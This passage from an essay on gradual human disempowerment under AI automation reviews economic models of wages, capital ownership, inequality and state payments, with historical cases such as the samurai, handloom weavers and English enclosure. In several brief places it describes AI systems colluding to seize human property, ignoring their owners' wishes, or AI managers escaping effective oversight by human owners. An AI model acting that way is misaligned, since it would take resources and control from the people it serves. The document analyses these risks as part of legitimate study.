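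Investment can delay or even prevent a fall in wages. Each new machine makes labor slightly scarcer relative to capital, so wages depend on how quickly new capital is built compared with how quickly work is automated. Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios with different combinations of the two.

| Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| The share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year | They keep rising, while output grows by about 2% a year |
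| Machines can do everything after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Machines can do everything after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation leaves many tasks that are hard to automate | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

These collapses are compatible with Restrepo's claim that workers gain as a group, because Restrepo's comparison has a different starting point. In both models, people earn what it would cost to replace them with machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages are the same under full automation as with no automation, and higher in between. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no automation, but today's workers are somewhere in the middle. The simulations start with about 61% of tasks automated, and with the parameters Korinek and Suh chose, wages would fall by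 about 64% from there.

In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that moving from today's partial automation to full automation would benefit workers. They point out that wages have historically fallen when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. They also question whether employers would keep paying people what their work is worth, since the owners of AI might change the rules to pay less if they gained overwhelming political power. Restrepo's formula for wages assumes competitive markets, which depend on laws that workers would need some influence to defend.

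### When land and energy are scarce

Wages can fall further if production needs something that neither people nor machines can make more of, such as land. Suppose a fixed area of land produces √*N* units of food, where *N* is the total amount of work done on it. With one worker and no machines, output is 1, and in a competitive market the worker and the landowner get 0.5 each. Now suppose 99 machines are added, each of which works as well as the person. Output rises to 10. But with so much labour on the same land, an extra worker adds only 0.05, so the wage falls by 90%, while the rent rises from 0.5 to 5. If a person needs 0.1 to survive, the worker can no longer live on the wage, even though the economy produces ten times as much food.

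When machines can do all work, the cost of running them sets the wage, and that cost may be lower than what a person needs to live on. Korinek (2021) drew this conclusion in a presentation, and a model he had developed with the economist Joseph Stiglitz gives the same result. In the long run, the gains go to the owners of land and energy. The Korinek and Suh model behaves similarly when a scarce mineral that receives 10% of income is added. Wages then peak after about ten years and fall to the machine's level by year 25, even if some tasks always require people.

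These results differ from Restrepo's because they assume that something besides compute and human skill is scarce. He accepts that his argument about a zone without AI breaks down if the zone has to compete for land and energy. But he expects AGI to increase the supply of both, and he points out that the total of wages and income from other scarce resources would still rise. In the land example, that total rises from 1 to 5.05. A family that owned its farm would be much better off, but a tenant could starve. Workers in Restrepo's economy suffer relative disempowerment, but scarce land could make it absolute for people without property.

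### The horse

Something similar has already happened to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and motor vehicles had taken over most of their work. In Britain, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the number of working horses peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and had fallen below 2 million by 1924. Railways had not hurt them, because horses were still needed to carry goods to and from the station, but vehicles with internal combustion engines could do that too. Clark points out that there was always a wage at which the horses could have kept their jobs, but it became too low to pay for their feed.

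This is the same mechanism as in the land example, and it applies to human workers too. The analogy with horses fails in what happened next. Horse numbers fell largely because owners stopped breeding animals they had no use for, whereas people decide for themselves whether to have children. Horses also couldn't own land or vote for a pension, but people without work can live on property or state payments, as long as they manage to keep them. And horses could do only a few kinds of work, while handloom weavers who lost their trade to power looms could look for jobs that no machine could do. People would lose that option if machines could do everything.

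Some horses kept their places, especially in riding and racing, because their customers wanted a horse and not just transport.

### Would people still pay for human work?

The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that people will keep wanting things because other people made them. Neil Thompson and his co-authors make a similar point in the NBER discussion, using the example of sport. Spectators pay to see human struggle and achievement, which no amount of compute can supply.

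This challenges Restrepo's premise that *α* is always finite, and it could change his results a great deal. If people always spend 10% of their income on work that only a person can do, the labour share can never fall below 10%, and wages grow as fast as the economy. With 99 units of compute, total wages would then be about 11 instead of 1.

Restrepo replies in his slides that human art and sport would have to compete with entertainment made by AI, so people might not keep spending a fixed share of their income on them. He adds that even if everyone thought some form of art infinitely valuable, only a few performers would earn the growing wages. This second reply is stronger for recorded music, where one singer can serve millions of listeners, than for teaching or nursing, where each person can serve only a few. Thompson and colleagues note that people spend a larger share of their income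 on healthcare, education and entertainment as they get richer. That helps workers only if customers insist on a human being, and nobody knows how many would once the alternative was better and much cheaper.

Societies could also reserve some jobs for people by law or custom. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. They find that wages can keep growing if there are enough of these jobs, even after machines can do all work. The jobs could survive even if customers did not prefer human workers, but lawmakers would have to keep protecting them against pressure to cut costs.

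### Would the labour share fall all the way to zero?

The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could cut the labour share a lot, but considers a fall to zero an extreme case. He argues that this would happen only if machines could perfectly replace people in every task or if capital kept growing faster than labour forever. For capital to keep growing this way, investment would have to stay profitable however much capital already existed, and firms would have to swap people for machines far more readily than most studies find they do today.

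Rapid progress makes it harder, in one respect, for the owners of capital to end up with all income, because their equipment becomes obsolete. Albrecht suggests that cutting-edge AI hardware might lose 30% of its value each year. If savers also want a 3% return, an investment has to earn 33% a year to be worthwhile. If returns eventually fell below this level, capital would stop growing, and its owners might end up with 70% or 80% of income instead of all of it.

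Restrepo simply assumes that compute keeps growing, which is a gap in his model. If compute stopped growing at 3 units in the table above, the labour share would settle at 25%. But obsolescence is weaker evidence for a limit than it seems, because old chips lose value largely when new ones do more computing for the same money, and that improvement also makes compute grow.

Thompson and colleagues give other reasons to expect slower growth. Annual performance gains in standard microprocessors fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. Specialised AI chips have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. In October 2025, the three also wrote that AI would cost orders of magnitude more than people for many tasks. They cited a study of computer vision which estimated that people would remain cheaper for decades at some tasks that machines could already do, even if the cost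 of automation halved every year.

Better software could overcome some of these hardware limits. According to the same source, better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have. Slow hardware could therefore delay the fall in labour's share of income without limiting how far it falls.

A labour share of 25% would be less than half of today's share in the United States. Workers would keep some leverage, and a general strike would still cause an economic crisis. The argument for gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on the share reaching zero, but it is much weaker at 25% than at 1%.

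### What the data show so far

We cannot tell from current data which model is right about the long run. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, wages rise slightly before they collapse, so good wages today don't prove that wages will stay good. A falling labour share doesn't prove that AI is replacing people either, because it could have other causes. The data are more useful for checking whether employers have begun to replace people in the jobs that AI can already do.

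In the third quarter of 2026, US workers received 52.7% of the output of the nonfarm business sector, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output per hour rose 2.4% over the previous year, while hourly pay rose only 0.7% after inflation.

Most of the long decline in US workers' share of income came before generative AI. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the share was 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) puts it at 63.9% in early 2000, so the steepest part of the fall came in the following decade. *US workers’ share of GDP falls to record low* (Sunil, 2026) attributes the decline to automation, globalisation and weaker unions. AI may have contributed to the latest drop,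 from 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026, but the share alone doesn't show how much of that drop is due to AI rather than these other causes.

Productivity should rise if AI is doing a lot of useful work. It has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, barely above the average of 2.2% since 1947. In the third quarter of 2026 it grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, but a single quarter is weak evidence of a trend.

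The best-known evidence of displacement concerns young workers. Using records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, after controlling for firm-wide changes. Employment of experienced workers in exposed occupations remained stable. The losses were concentrated in jobs where AI does the work instead of helping people do it, and employers mainly employed fewer people rather than lowering pay.

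The three researchers revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* in August 2026 with data up to June. On a simpler measure, which compares young people in highly exposed jobs with others their age, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19%, according to 冷眸 (2026) in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, on the Chinese news site Huxiu. The gap came mostly from reduced hiring, and it doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs to AI. The researchers found no widespread displacement across the economy.

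Their revision also lists reasons for caution. The gap shrinks when the researchers allow for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in some national surveys. The results depend more on the choice of statistical model once they allow for changes in firms' overall hiring.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent US graduates in June, July and August 2026, whether compared with graduates in earlier summers, older graduates or young people without a degree. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

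Both findings could be correct. If a graduate who cannot find work as a programmer takes a job in a shop, employment in an exposed occupation falls without unemployment rising. The graduate would still be employed, but would have been displaced in the way that matters for income and influence. Neither study can show whether these young people will catch up later.

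## Whether property or state payments would keep people in power

If machines could do every job, perhaps everyone could live as many retired people do now, comfortably and without working, on savings, property and a state pension. There would be plenty to live on, because the economy in Restrepo's model is much larger, but nearly all the income goes to the owners of compute. Most people own very little, and property might give even those who own a lot less influence than it does today.

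### Why inequality might stop correcting itself

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel set out the problem of ownership in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025). They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it, because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think this claim was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

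They compare the owners of capital to people who own the wells in a desert. Suppose the owners sell 1,000 litres of water a day at $1 a litre. Each owner can earn more by digging another well, but once they all do so and sell 3,000 litres a day, the price falls to 25 cents a litre. Their combined daily income drops from $1,000 to $750, and everyone else gets cheap water.

As machines spread in the past, workers became more valuable and the return on each machine fell. On this view, inequality from saving and investment corrected itself, and capital's share of income in developed countries stayed between 20% and 40%. If machines no longer need workers, each additional robot can be about as useful as the last. Capital's share then rises towards 100%, and the owners' saving no longer raises anyone's wages.

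Few people would start with much productive property. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The richest 1% of US households hold 54% of the publicly traded shares that households own, while the poorer half hold 1%. The poorer half have about 50% of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to producing chips, robots or energy.

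If everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, inequality would settle at a very high level. Trammell and Patel suggest a Gini coefficient for income of 0.95, on a scale where 0 means everyone has the same income and 1 means one person has all of it. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes how people's relative wealth would stop changing in such a society. AI would do the work of entrepreneurs too, so nobody could get rich by founding a business, and equally good AI advisers would earn everyone the same return.

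Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep growing instead, partly because people save at different rates. Suppose two families each have $100,000 in an economy where capital earns 10%. One spends a fifth of its income and the other spends half, so their wealth grows by 8% and 5% a year. After 50 years the first family is about four times as rich as the second, and the second cannot catch up by working harder.

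Large investors may also earn higher returns than small savers. Young companies often grow fastest while they are private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. The share of US corporate capital in private firms has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel link this to the growing importance of technology that outsiders find hard to value and that loses value if a firm reveals the details. Large funds can hire experts to examine such firms, which small savers can't afford to do. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that AI could narrow this gap by making firms easier to value or by helping small savers pool their money.

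Inheritance would matter more because new generations could no longer build their own wealth from wages. A child's wealth would depend on how much the parents had and passed on. An heir who squandered a fortune could rarely earn it back, so rich families would probably make more use of trusts that limit how quickly their descendants can spend.

All of this requires machine-made substitutes for nearly everything that people make, and returns that stay high as capital grows. Albrecht's argument about obsolete equipment gives some reason to doubt that returns would stay high. All of this also assumes that the winners are human, which many of the replies reject.

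### Would property law last?

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the reasoning but lists its assumptions. People have to remain the main owners of capital and keep control of their investments, and the law has to protect private property on any scale. He considers the conclusion "basic math" if all this holds, but he doesn't expect it to.

AI systems might need to buy, sell and sign contracts for themselves, and Mowshowitz argues that they would struggle to do so if the law did not let them own property. If it did, he argues, they would earn the best returns and eventually hold most of the capital, even if nobody took anything from a human owner. He adds that AI systems might also agree to seize human property while respecting one another's, since groups that lost power but kept their wealth have often had it seized.

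The risk to property owners depends on whether AI systems obey anyone. Systems that ignore their owners' wishes have no reason to respect their property rights, but that would be a failure of AI alignment. If AI systems do what their owners want, property law changes only when the people who control the state change it. Those people might be large owners themselves, and a court that protects a billionaire's shares will usually protect a pensioner's too. Open confiscation therefore seems less likely than gradual rule changes that favour the largest owners, for example in how companies treat small shareholders.

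Mowshowitz also disputes that inequality would be bad in itself. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. He worries that enough wealth gives its owners power, which they can use to take away the comfortable life that made the inequality tolerable.

### Growing richer with a shrinking share

People's share of wealth can shrink even if the law perfectly protects their property. Suppose people own 90% of all capital, machine-run firms own the other 10%, and all capital earns 10% a year. If people spend 40% of their earnings and the firms reinvest everything, people's wealth grows by 6% a year and the firms' by 10%.

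| Years | Human wealth | Firms' wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 1,658 | 1,174 | 59% |
| 100 | 30,537 | 137,806 | 18% |

After 50 years people are about 18 times richer, and after 100 years they are about 339 times richer and can spend 339 times as much. Yet they lose their majority of capital after about 59 years and hold less than a fifth of it by the end. This is relative disempowerment, even though their standard of living rises every year.

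The ratio of human wealth to the firms' wealth after *t* years is

9 × (1.06 / 1.10)^*t*,

so the result depends heavily on how much people spend. If they spent only 1 point a year, they would still own 78% after a century. A billionaire can live very well on 1% of a fortune, but someone with modest savings can't. The small owners would fall behind first.

The illustration also depends on the large assumption that machine-run firms could accumulate capital without enriching any human owner. When a firm reinvests its profits, its shareholders normally get richer. If people owned all the shares in these firms, they would own all the capital however fast the firms grew. For the firms to have no human owner, the law would have to let AI systems hold property, or let a firm belong to something like a foundation with no human beneficiaries. Alternatively, people might keep the shares but lose any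 practical way to collect the profits or replace the management.

AI systems could also build up capital by saving wages. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson doubts that they would have much to save. More compute means more AI workers, so competition between them could push their pay down to the cost of running them. Governments could tax any pay above that cost at more than 50%. One reply was that companies face competition too, yet some earn more than their costs, reinvest the difference and gain a lasting advantage from their size.

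Davidson also sees no reason why competition should favour AI systems that own themselves. An owner can tell an AI system to make as much money as possible and then leave it alone, and that system should do as well as one with no owner. This is a strong argument that AI would not acquire legal title to most capital, but a weaker one that the owner would keep effective control. Kulveit illustrates the difference with HM Revenue and Customs, which still collects Britain's taxes in the king's name. Medieval kings had a real say in what their customs officers collected and how the money was spent, while today's king has almost none.

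### Why ownership may not keep up with rapid change

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that people would lose economic power even if they owned everything at the start and the transition were peaceful. His main example is the landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and still lost its dominance.

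In his account, a technological revolution changes which kinds of capital matter. Factories and railways earned more than farmland and could grow much faster, and AI may create equally unfamiliar kinds of property. Buying a little of everything, as people do today with index funds, may give owners only limited protection, because these funds mostly hold established companies, while much of the growth in a revolution comes from new ones. Some of the new companies need so little outside money that investors can never buy a large share.

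Even investors who find the right companies may not capture all the gains. Suppose a lender charges three AI-run businesses 10% interest because it cannot tell them apart. One earns 10%, another earns 12% and the third earns 30%. After paying interest, the third has 20 percentage points left to reinvest. To prevent this, human owners would have to act as a monopoly and know exactly how much each borrower could pay. Millidge thinks this is impossible in an economy that changes quickly, because nobody can predict which new activities will be valuable.

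Millidge argues that any such leak eventually dilutes the original owners' share, but the speed depends on the size of the leak. If the original owners keep a fraction *k* of the value their capital creates each time the economy doubles, and newcomers keep everything they make themselves, each doubling leaves the original owners with (1 + *k*) / 2 of their previous share. If they keep half, their share falls to about 6% of its starting level after ten doublings. If they keep 99%, it is still at about 95% after ten doublings and takes nearly 140 to halve. Millidge thinks that established owners probably receive less than half of new value in today's economy. If he is right, ten doublings would be enough to displace them.

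Finally, he argues that owners often have little control over what they own. Managers work on the business every day, and they know it better and care about it more than an investor who holds shares in hundreds of companies. AI managers would widen this gap because they could work faster and understand more than the investors supposed to supervise them. People might therefore lose effective control long before they lost their majority of the shares.

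Millidge concedes that most people would probably live better during this period, which could last for decades or centuries. He also sees little commercial reason for firms to build AI systems that act for themselves when they could build ones that follow instructions. Without independent systems, much of the value that the original owners gradually lost would go to other people.

### Can AI invest for everyone?

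Davidson replies that people would not have to find good investments themselves, because AI could do it for them, as venture capitalists invest other people's money today. Unless these systems were badly misaligned, a human investor would know as much about the new economy as any machine. A commenter on Millidge's essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong argued similarly that owners with reliably loyal AI would resemble aristocrats who owned a share of the capital and could also count on the same share of industrialists and workers to devote themselves to enriching them.

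This deals well with Millidge's first two points, and loyal AI could also help investors monitor managers. But it doesn't help people with nothing to invest, and it can't make up for the 4 points that people spend in the illustration, since the firms have good advice too. Davidson himself expects economic power to concentrate among a small number of people.

Good advice is also of limited use if the law keeps people out of the best investments. One commenter replied to Davidson that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with an AI adviser. That has partly changed. In November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had completed a public offering worth about $94 billion, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each. About 15% of the shares reportedly went to individual investors (Yicai, *Anthropic IPO中约15%股份售予散户投资者*, 2026).

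However, Anthropic was already valued at $965 billion when it first filed to go public in June, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*. The earlier gains had gone to people who could buy or receive shares while the company was private, as Trammell and Patel's argument would predict. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing the following week.

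Buying shares in Anthropic doesn't give people much control over it either. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reports that public shareholders get one vote per share, but that seven people together hold 50.1% of the voting power. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a separate trust elects most of the board, and adds that this arrangement could protect long-term research from investors who want quick profits. Someone could therefore own shares in the company that automated their job and have little say in what it did next, although in this case other people, not machines, hold the control.

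Legal barriers of this kind restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so they are better evidence that a few people would own most of the capital than that AI systems would own it.

### Losing savings without being able to work

Kulveit argued that if everyone lives on income from property or taxes, people depend more on the state to protect them. Davidson objected that property already depends entirely on the state. The reply in the same discussion was that this dependence becomes more dangerous when people can't earn wages.

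Suppose a nurse who earns $50,000 a year loses $100,000 of savings through fraud, a market crash or a change in the law. She has lost two years' pay, but her salary still lets her buy food and start saving again. Someone who lives on the income from $1 million in shares and loses them has no income left. If machines do all the work, that person could not get a job and would have to rely on relatives, charity or the state.

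People whose only income depends on the goodwill of regulators and fund managers would also have more reason to stay quiet than workers who expect to recover from a financial loss. Those workers can take a company to court or fund a campaign against the government.

### Living on state payments

People without property would need payments from the state, such as a universal basic income, a regular sum for everyone. If output per person grew a hundredfold, paying everyone today's average income would take only 1% of output. Mowshowitz therefore thinks a very small tax would be enough, provided people could still enforce it. Once the recipients have no leverage, he regards the payments as charity, whether they come from the government or private donors.

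Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracies. They think redistribution could become easier, because a state would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. The prospects are worse for countries that own few machines. Poor countries have been able to grow quickly by importing equipment for their underused workers, but this would no longer work. Their governments could not easily tax capital in other countries, so their citizens might have to rely on the generosity of foreign voters or companies.

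David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told 80,000 Hours that state payments would change politics even where governments could afford them. If a universal basic income is someone's only income, the only way to get ahead is to persuade the government to pay their group more. He expects many citizens to become something like full-time activists, which would make politics less stable and give governments a reason to reduce citizens' influence. People might also have to compete with claims made on behalf of AIs, because the resources that support one person could run many digital minds, and some voters or officials might come to see those minds as more deserving.

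Many pensioners depend on the state and still seem to have political influence, since politicians in many democracies are reluctant to cut their pensions. But pensioners have allies in workers, most of whom expect to draw a pension one day, and the state still needs those workers. If nobody worked, people living on state payments would keep their votes but lose these allies. Today's pensioners have both, so their experience doesn't show whether votes alone would be enough.

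The basic difficulty is that an income does not give people leverage. As Duvenaud puts it, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." A nurse and a UBI recipient may each receive $50,000 a year. But if a hospital's nurses stop work, it has to close wards, so its managers must negotiate. If UBI recipients protest, they have no work to withhold, and the government can save money by stopping their payments.

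Recipients would still have some influence, as customers, over what companies make. A shoe company that wants their money has to make shoes they like. But if taxes on companies fund the payments, the companies as a group are paying for their own sales. If the payments stopped, they would lose customers but keep the tax money and the shoes. Recipients therefore could not use a boycott to defend the payments.

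Trammell and Patel suggest that people who are not needed for production could still have power through their ability to do damage. They hope that a society could find some way to share such power widely without endangering everyone. Kulveit replied that biological weapons, which they mention, threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. If the threat did work, the state would have a reason to want a smaller population that was easier to control.

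Property is safer than a yearly payment in one respect, since a government would have to seize property but could simply stop making payments. Davidson suggests combining the two by giving everyone a sum that they must keep invested, so they could live on the returns without a new political decision each year. The state would still have to protect those investments, and people who could spend only the returns would have no more leverage over the state than other small shareholders have.

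## Historical groups that lost their position without military defeat

In 1876, Japan's government replaced the yearly stipends of the samurai, its hereditary warriors, with interest-bearing bonds, which is close to what Davidson suggests. No foreign army had defeated the samurai, but the state had found other people to do its fighting and governing. English handloom weavers, villagers who relied on common land, the British landed aristocracy and the British monarchy also lost most of their position in peacetime, although the monarchy is a doubtful case. These histories give some idea of what happens to people when institutions stop needing them and how far legal rights protect them.

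### The samurai

The samurai did little fighting during the more than two centuries of peace before 1868, but only they had the right to serve as soldiers. They also staffed the governments of more than 260 domains, whose lords paid most of them a hereditary stipend in rice. With their families, they made up about 6% of the population.

In 1868, samurai from a few western domains overthrew the shogun, Japan's military ruler, and soon began to dismantle the privileges of their own class. The new government abolished the domains in 1871 and took over paying the samurai's stipends, which consumed roughly a third of its revenue. In 1873 it introduced conscription, so farmers' sons with rifles could do the fighting and it no longer needed most of the samurai it was paying. In 1876 it made it compulsory for samurai to exchange their stipends for government bonds and banned them from wearing swords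 in public.

The terms favoured poorer samurai. The largest stipends became bonds worth five years' income at 5% interest, which paid a quarter of the old income each year. The smallest became bonds worth 14 years' income at 7%, which paid 98% of the old income. But a small stipend had rarely been enough to live on, and the interest was fixed while the price of rice roughly doubled between 1877 and 1880. Many holders sold their bonds, or lost the money in businesses they didn't know how to run. Davidson's proposal could avoid part of this problem if people held shares in the whole economy, because the value of the shares would tend to rise with output and prices.

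In 1877 Saigō Takamori, who had helped overthrow the shogun, led tens of thousands of samurai from the southern domain of Satsuma in a rebellion. A largely conscript army defeated them within eight months. By then the samurai had lost their stipends, their swords and their monopoly on military service, so the defeat did not cause their decline, but it ended any realistic hope of reversing it.

Former samurai held most senior government posts for decades, and many others became policemen or teachers, because they could read and knew how to run an office. Those who found no such work often became poor. The leaders who abolished the class did very well, which fits Davidson's prediction of concentrated power better than a scenario in which nobody wins.

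### Handloom weavers

British hand-loom weavers prospered when spinning was mechanised, then lost their position to the power loom. Factories began spinning cotton in the 1770s and soon produced huge amounts of cheap yarn, which people still had to weave by hand at home. By the early nineteenth century, one in ten British men wove cotton and earned two or three times as much as a labourer, according to *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2016).

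Allen argues that this high pay made the power loom worth inventing. William Horrocks patented the first commercially successful version in 1803. Allowing for stoppages, it passed the thread across the cloth about 35 times a minute, while a good handloom weaver managed 65. It could still compete because factories ran longer hours, hired women at lower wages, and used a second machine to prepare the yarn, and because cloth was expensive. Allen calculates that if weavers had earned only a building labourer's wage, cloth would have been about 11% cheaper and a power loom would have needed about 64 passes a minute to be worth installing. By his account, engineers did not reach that speed under those conditions until 1822. He doubts anyone would have paid for so much extra development.

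After small changes, power looms could weave linen, but manufacturers in Ulster kept using handlooms in the 1840s, when a weaver cost them about a shilling a day. They switched after the Irish famine, when there were fewer workers and wages rose. This suggests that scarce skills give workers leverage but also give employers a reason to look for a substitute.

A handloom weaver's average weekly wage fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, according to Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). According to evidence given to a parliamentary committee in 1835, a weaver's weekly income could buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 (taking an average of flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat), but only 103 pounds by 1818–1825. In the best years weavers had reportedly worked four days a week, but by the 1830s many were thought to work 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week.

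Yet the number of weavers kept rising, from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820 and about 250,000 in 1834, so the trade would have looked healthy from employment figures alone. Some weavers may have valued their independence too much to work in a factory. Most had few alternatives, because no other industry was growing fast enough to take them and factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820.

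The power loom cannot explain the whole collapse in handloom wages, which Allen dates mainly to the years after 1815, later than Acemoglu and Johnson do. In 1820 Britain had only 14,150 power looms, or one for every 17 handloom weavers, so machines were not yet doing most of the weaving. Weaving was easy to learn, and part of the early fall probably came from the number of people who had joined the trade while it paid well. But by 1833 there were at least 100,000 power looms, and after that handloom wages had no chance of recovering.

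The weavers kept their looms and their freedom to work, but most could not vote and the law prevented them from bargaining collectively. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand political reform, partly because of the weavers' distress. Mounted troops charged the crowd in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. Force made it harder for the weavers to defend themselves through politics, though it had not taken away their trade.

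When machines took over spinning, many of the displaced spinners found work as weavers, and some observers concluded that mechanisation would always be this painless. The economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that the weavers' experience helped to change his mind. In 1821 he added a chapter on the dangers of machinery to his main book, and wrote in a letter that there would be no demand for labour if machines could do all the work.

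British workers as a whole did eventually benefit, but Acemoglu and Johnson date widely shared gains to after about 1850, when new industries were creating new kinds of work. These gains came too late for most of the weavers. By mid-century, building labourers earned three or four times as much as those who still wove by hand.

### Villagers and the commons

Acemoglu and Johnson think that weavers would have struggled to return to farming, partly because common land had shrunk. In much of England, villagers once had the right to graze animals on the fields after harvest, cut turf for fuel and dig clay for building. Enclosure ended these rights and divided the land into separate private farms.

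English villagers who owned some land lost leverage, without any automation, when enclosure stopped requiring their consent. Before Parliament developed a procedure for it in the eighteenth century, every landowner in a parish had to agree before the whole parish could be enclosed, so even the smallest had a veto. Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024), in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, explain that Parliament generally required the support of people who owned about three-quarters of the land by value. Suppose two families owned land worth £7,600 in a parish worth £10,000, and 60 families owned the rest. The two could push enclosure through under the new rule even if the other 60 objected, whereas any one of the 62 could have stopped it under the old rule. Villagers who owned no land had no vote on the petition.

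Heldring and colleagues estimated the effects of enclosure using differences in how often groups of local MPs approved enclosure petitions. Where these differences determined whether a parish enclosed, enclosure raised wheat yields by 45%. The average effect across all parishes was only about 10% or 11%, because many had already enclosed some of their land. Allen had earlier found a gain of only 1.9%. Heldring and colleagues also estimated that enclosure made the distribution of land more unequal, raising the Gini coefficient for land values by 0.22, compared with an average of 0.74.

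Enclosure was slow and careful. In the Wiltshire parish of Kingston Deverill, the commissioners took more than three years from their first meeting to their final decision. Commissioners heard evidence about who used the commons, and villagers could appeal to the courts. But many rights were informal and hard to prove, and some villagers received no compensation. Those who were given land had to help pay for surveys, fences and roads, at an average of at least £12 an acre. A farmer with 20 acres might owe £240, almost five times the farm's annual income, which may have forced some people to sell. A Cato Institute research brief cites an earlier finding that the number of small landowners fell by 21% in Northamptonshire parishes after enclosure but did not change in unenclosed ones.

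Karl Marx called enclosure robbery, and the historian E. P. Thompson agreed, though he added that it followed rules made by property owners. Most historians now think enclosure involved little corruption. That makes the case more worrying for anyone who relies on property law for protection, because the law can dispossess people even when officials apply it scrupulously.

Historians disagree about how much ordinary labourers lost. Humphries, in *Enclosures, Common Rights, and Women*, used the prices of similar goods to value common rights, and argued that they mattered a great deal to working families. Women and children used these rights most, so the loss of the rights left whole families more dependent on wages. J. M. Neeson, in *Commoners* (1993), also found that common rights had given many villagers some independence from employers. *‘The Bull is Half the Herd’* calculates how much land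 cow-keepers needed to be as well off as before, and concludes that even those who received some land lost out.

By contrast, *Parliamentary enclosure and the emergence of an English agricultural proletariat* (2001) examines ten settlements in the south and east Midlands and finds that most labourers there had no common rights before enclosure. The two views may be partly compatible, because a family with no legal right to graze a cow could still have gathered fuel. But the evidence is too mixed to conclude that enclosure turned independent villagers into wage labourers everywhere.

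Opponents of enclosure petitioned Parliament, refused to sign documents and sometimes pulled down fences, but they rarely stopped it for long. By about 1900 virtually all of England was in private, consolidated ownership, according to NBER's *Enclosure of Rural England Boosted Productivity and Inequality* (2022), and the common rights were never restored.

### The landed aristocracy

The great landowners who gained from enclosure later lost their own position. In the 1870s roughly 7,000 people owned about four-fifths of the land in the United Kingdom. Landed families filled much of Parliament, provided the army's officers and ran the counties as unpaid magistrates. The historian David Cannadine describes their decline in *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990).

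British landowners' income from farmland fell first. Railways and steamships brought cheap grain from North America, and the price of wheat in Britain fell by more than half between the early 1870s and the mid-1890s. Tenants could no longer pay the old rents. A tariff on imported grain would have helped the landowners, but by the 1880s many more townspeople could vote, and they wanted cheap bread.

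Other people were also taking over the aristocracy's roles. The army stopped selling officers' commissions in 1871, and elected councils took over most county government in 1889. Bankers and manufacturers built fortunes that rivalled those of the dukes. The top rate of a new tax on inherited estates rose from 8% in 1894 to 40% in 1919 and 80% in 1949. After the House of Lords rejected the government's budget in 1909, the government eventually threatened to have the king create hundreds of new lords who would vote its way. The Lords gave in, and under the Parliament Act 1911 they could delay most laws but no longer block them.

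The aristocracy failed to dominate industry despite having money, connections and plenty of warning. Duvenaud raised this puzzle in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, saying that landed families "somehow" took little part in the new wealth. The economists Matthias Doepke and Fabrizio Zilibotti suggested an answer in *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism* (2008). In their model, parents encourage the habits that will be most useful to their children. Craftsmen and merchants earned little when young and much more later, so their parents taught them patience. Landowners received similar rents every year whether or not they were patient, so their families cultivated a taste for leisure. When factories made it profitable to save and wait, the craftsmen's and merchants' children were better prepared.

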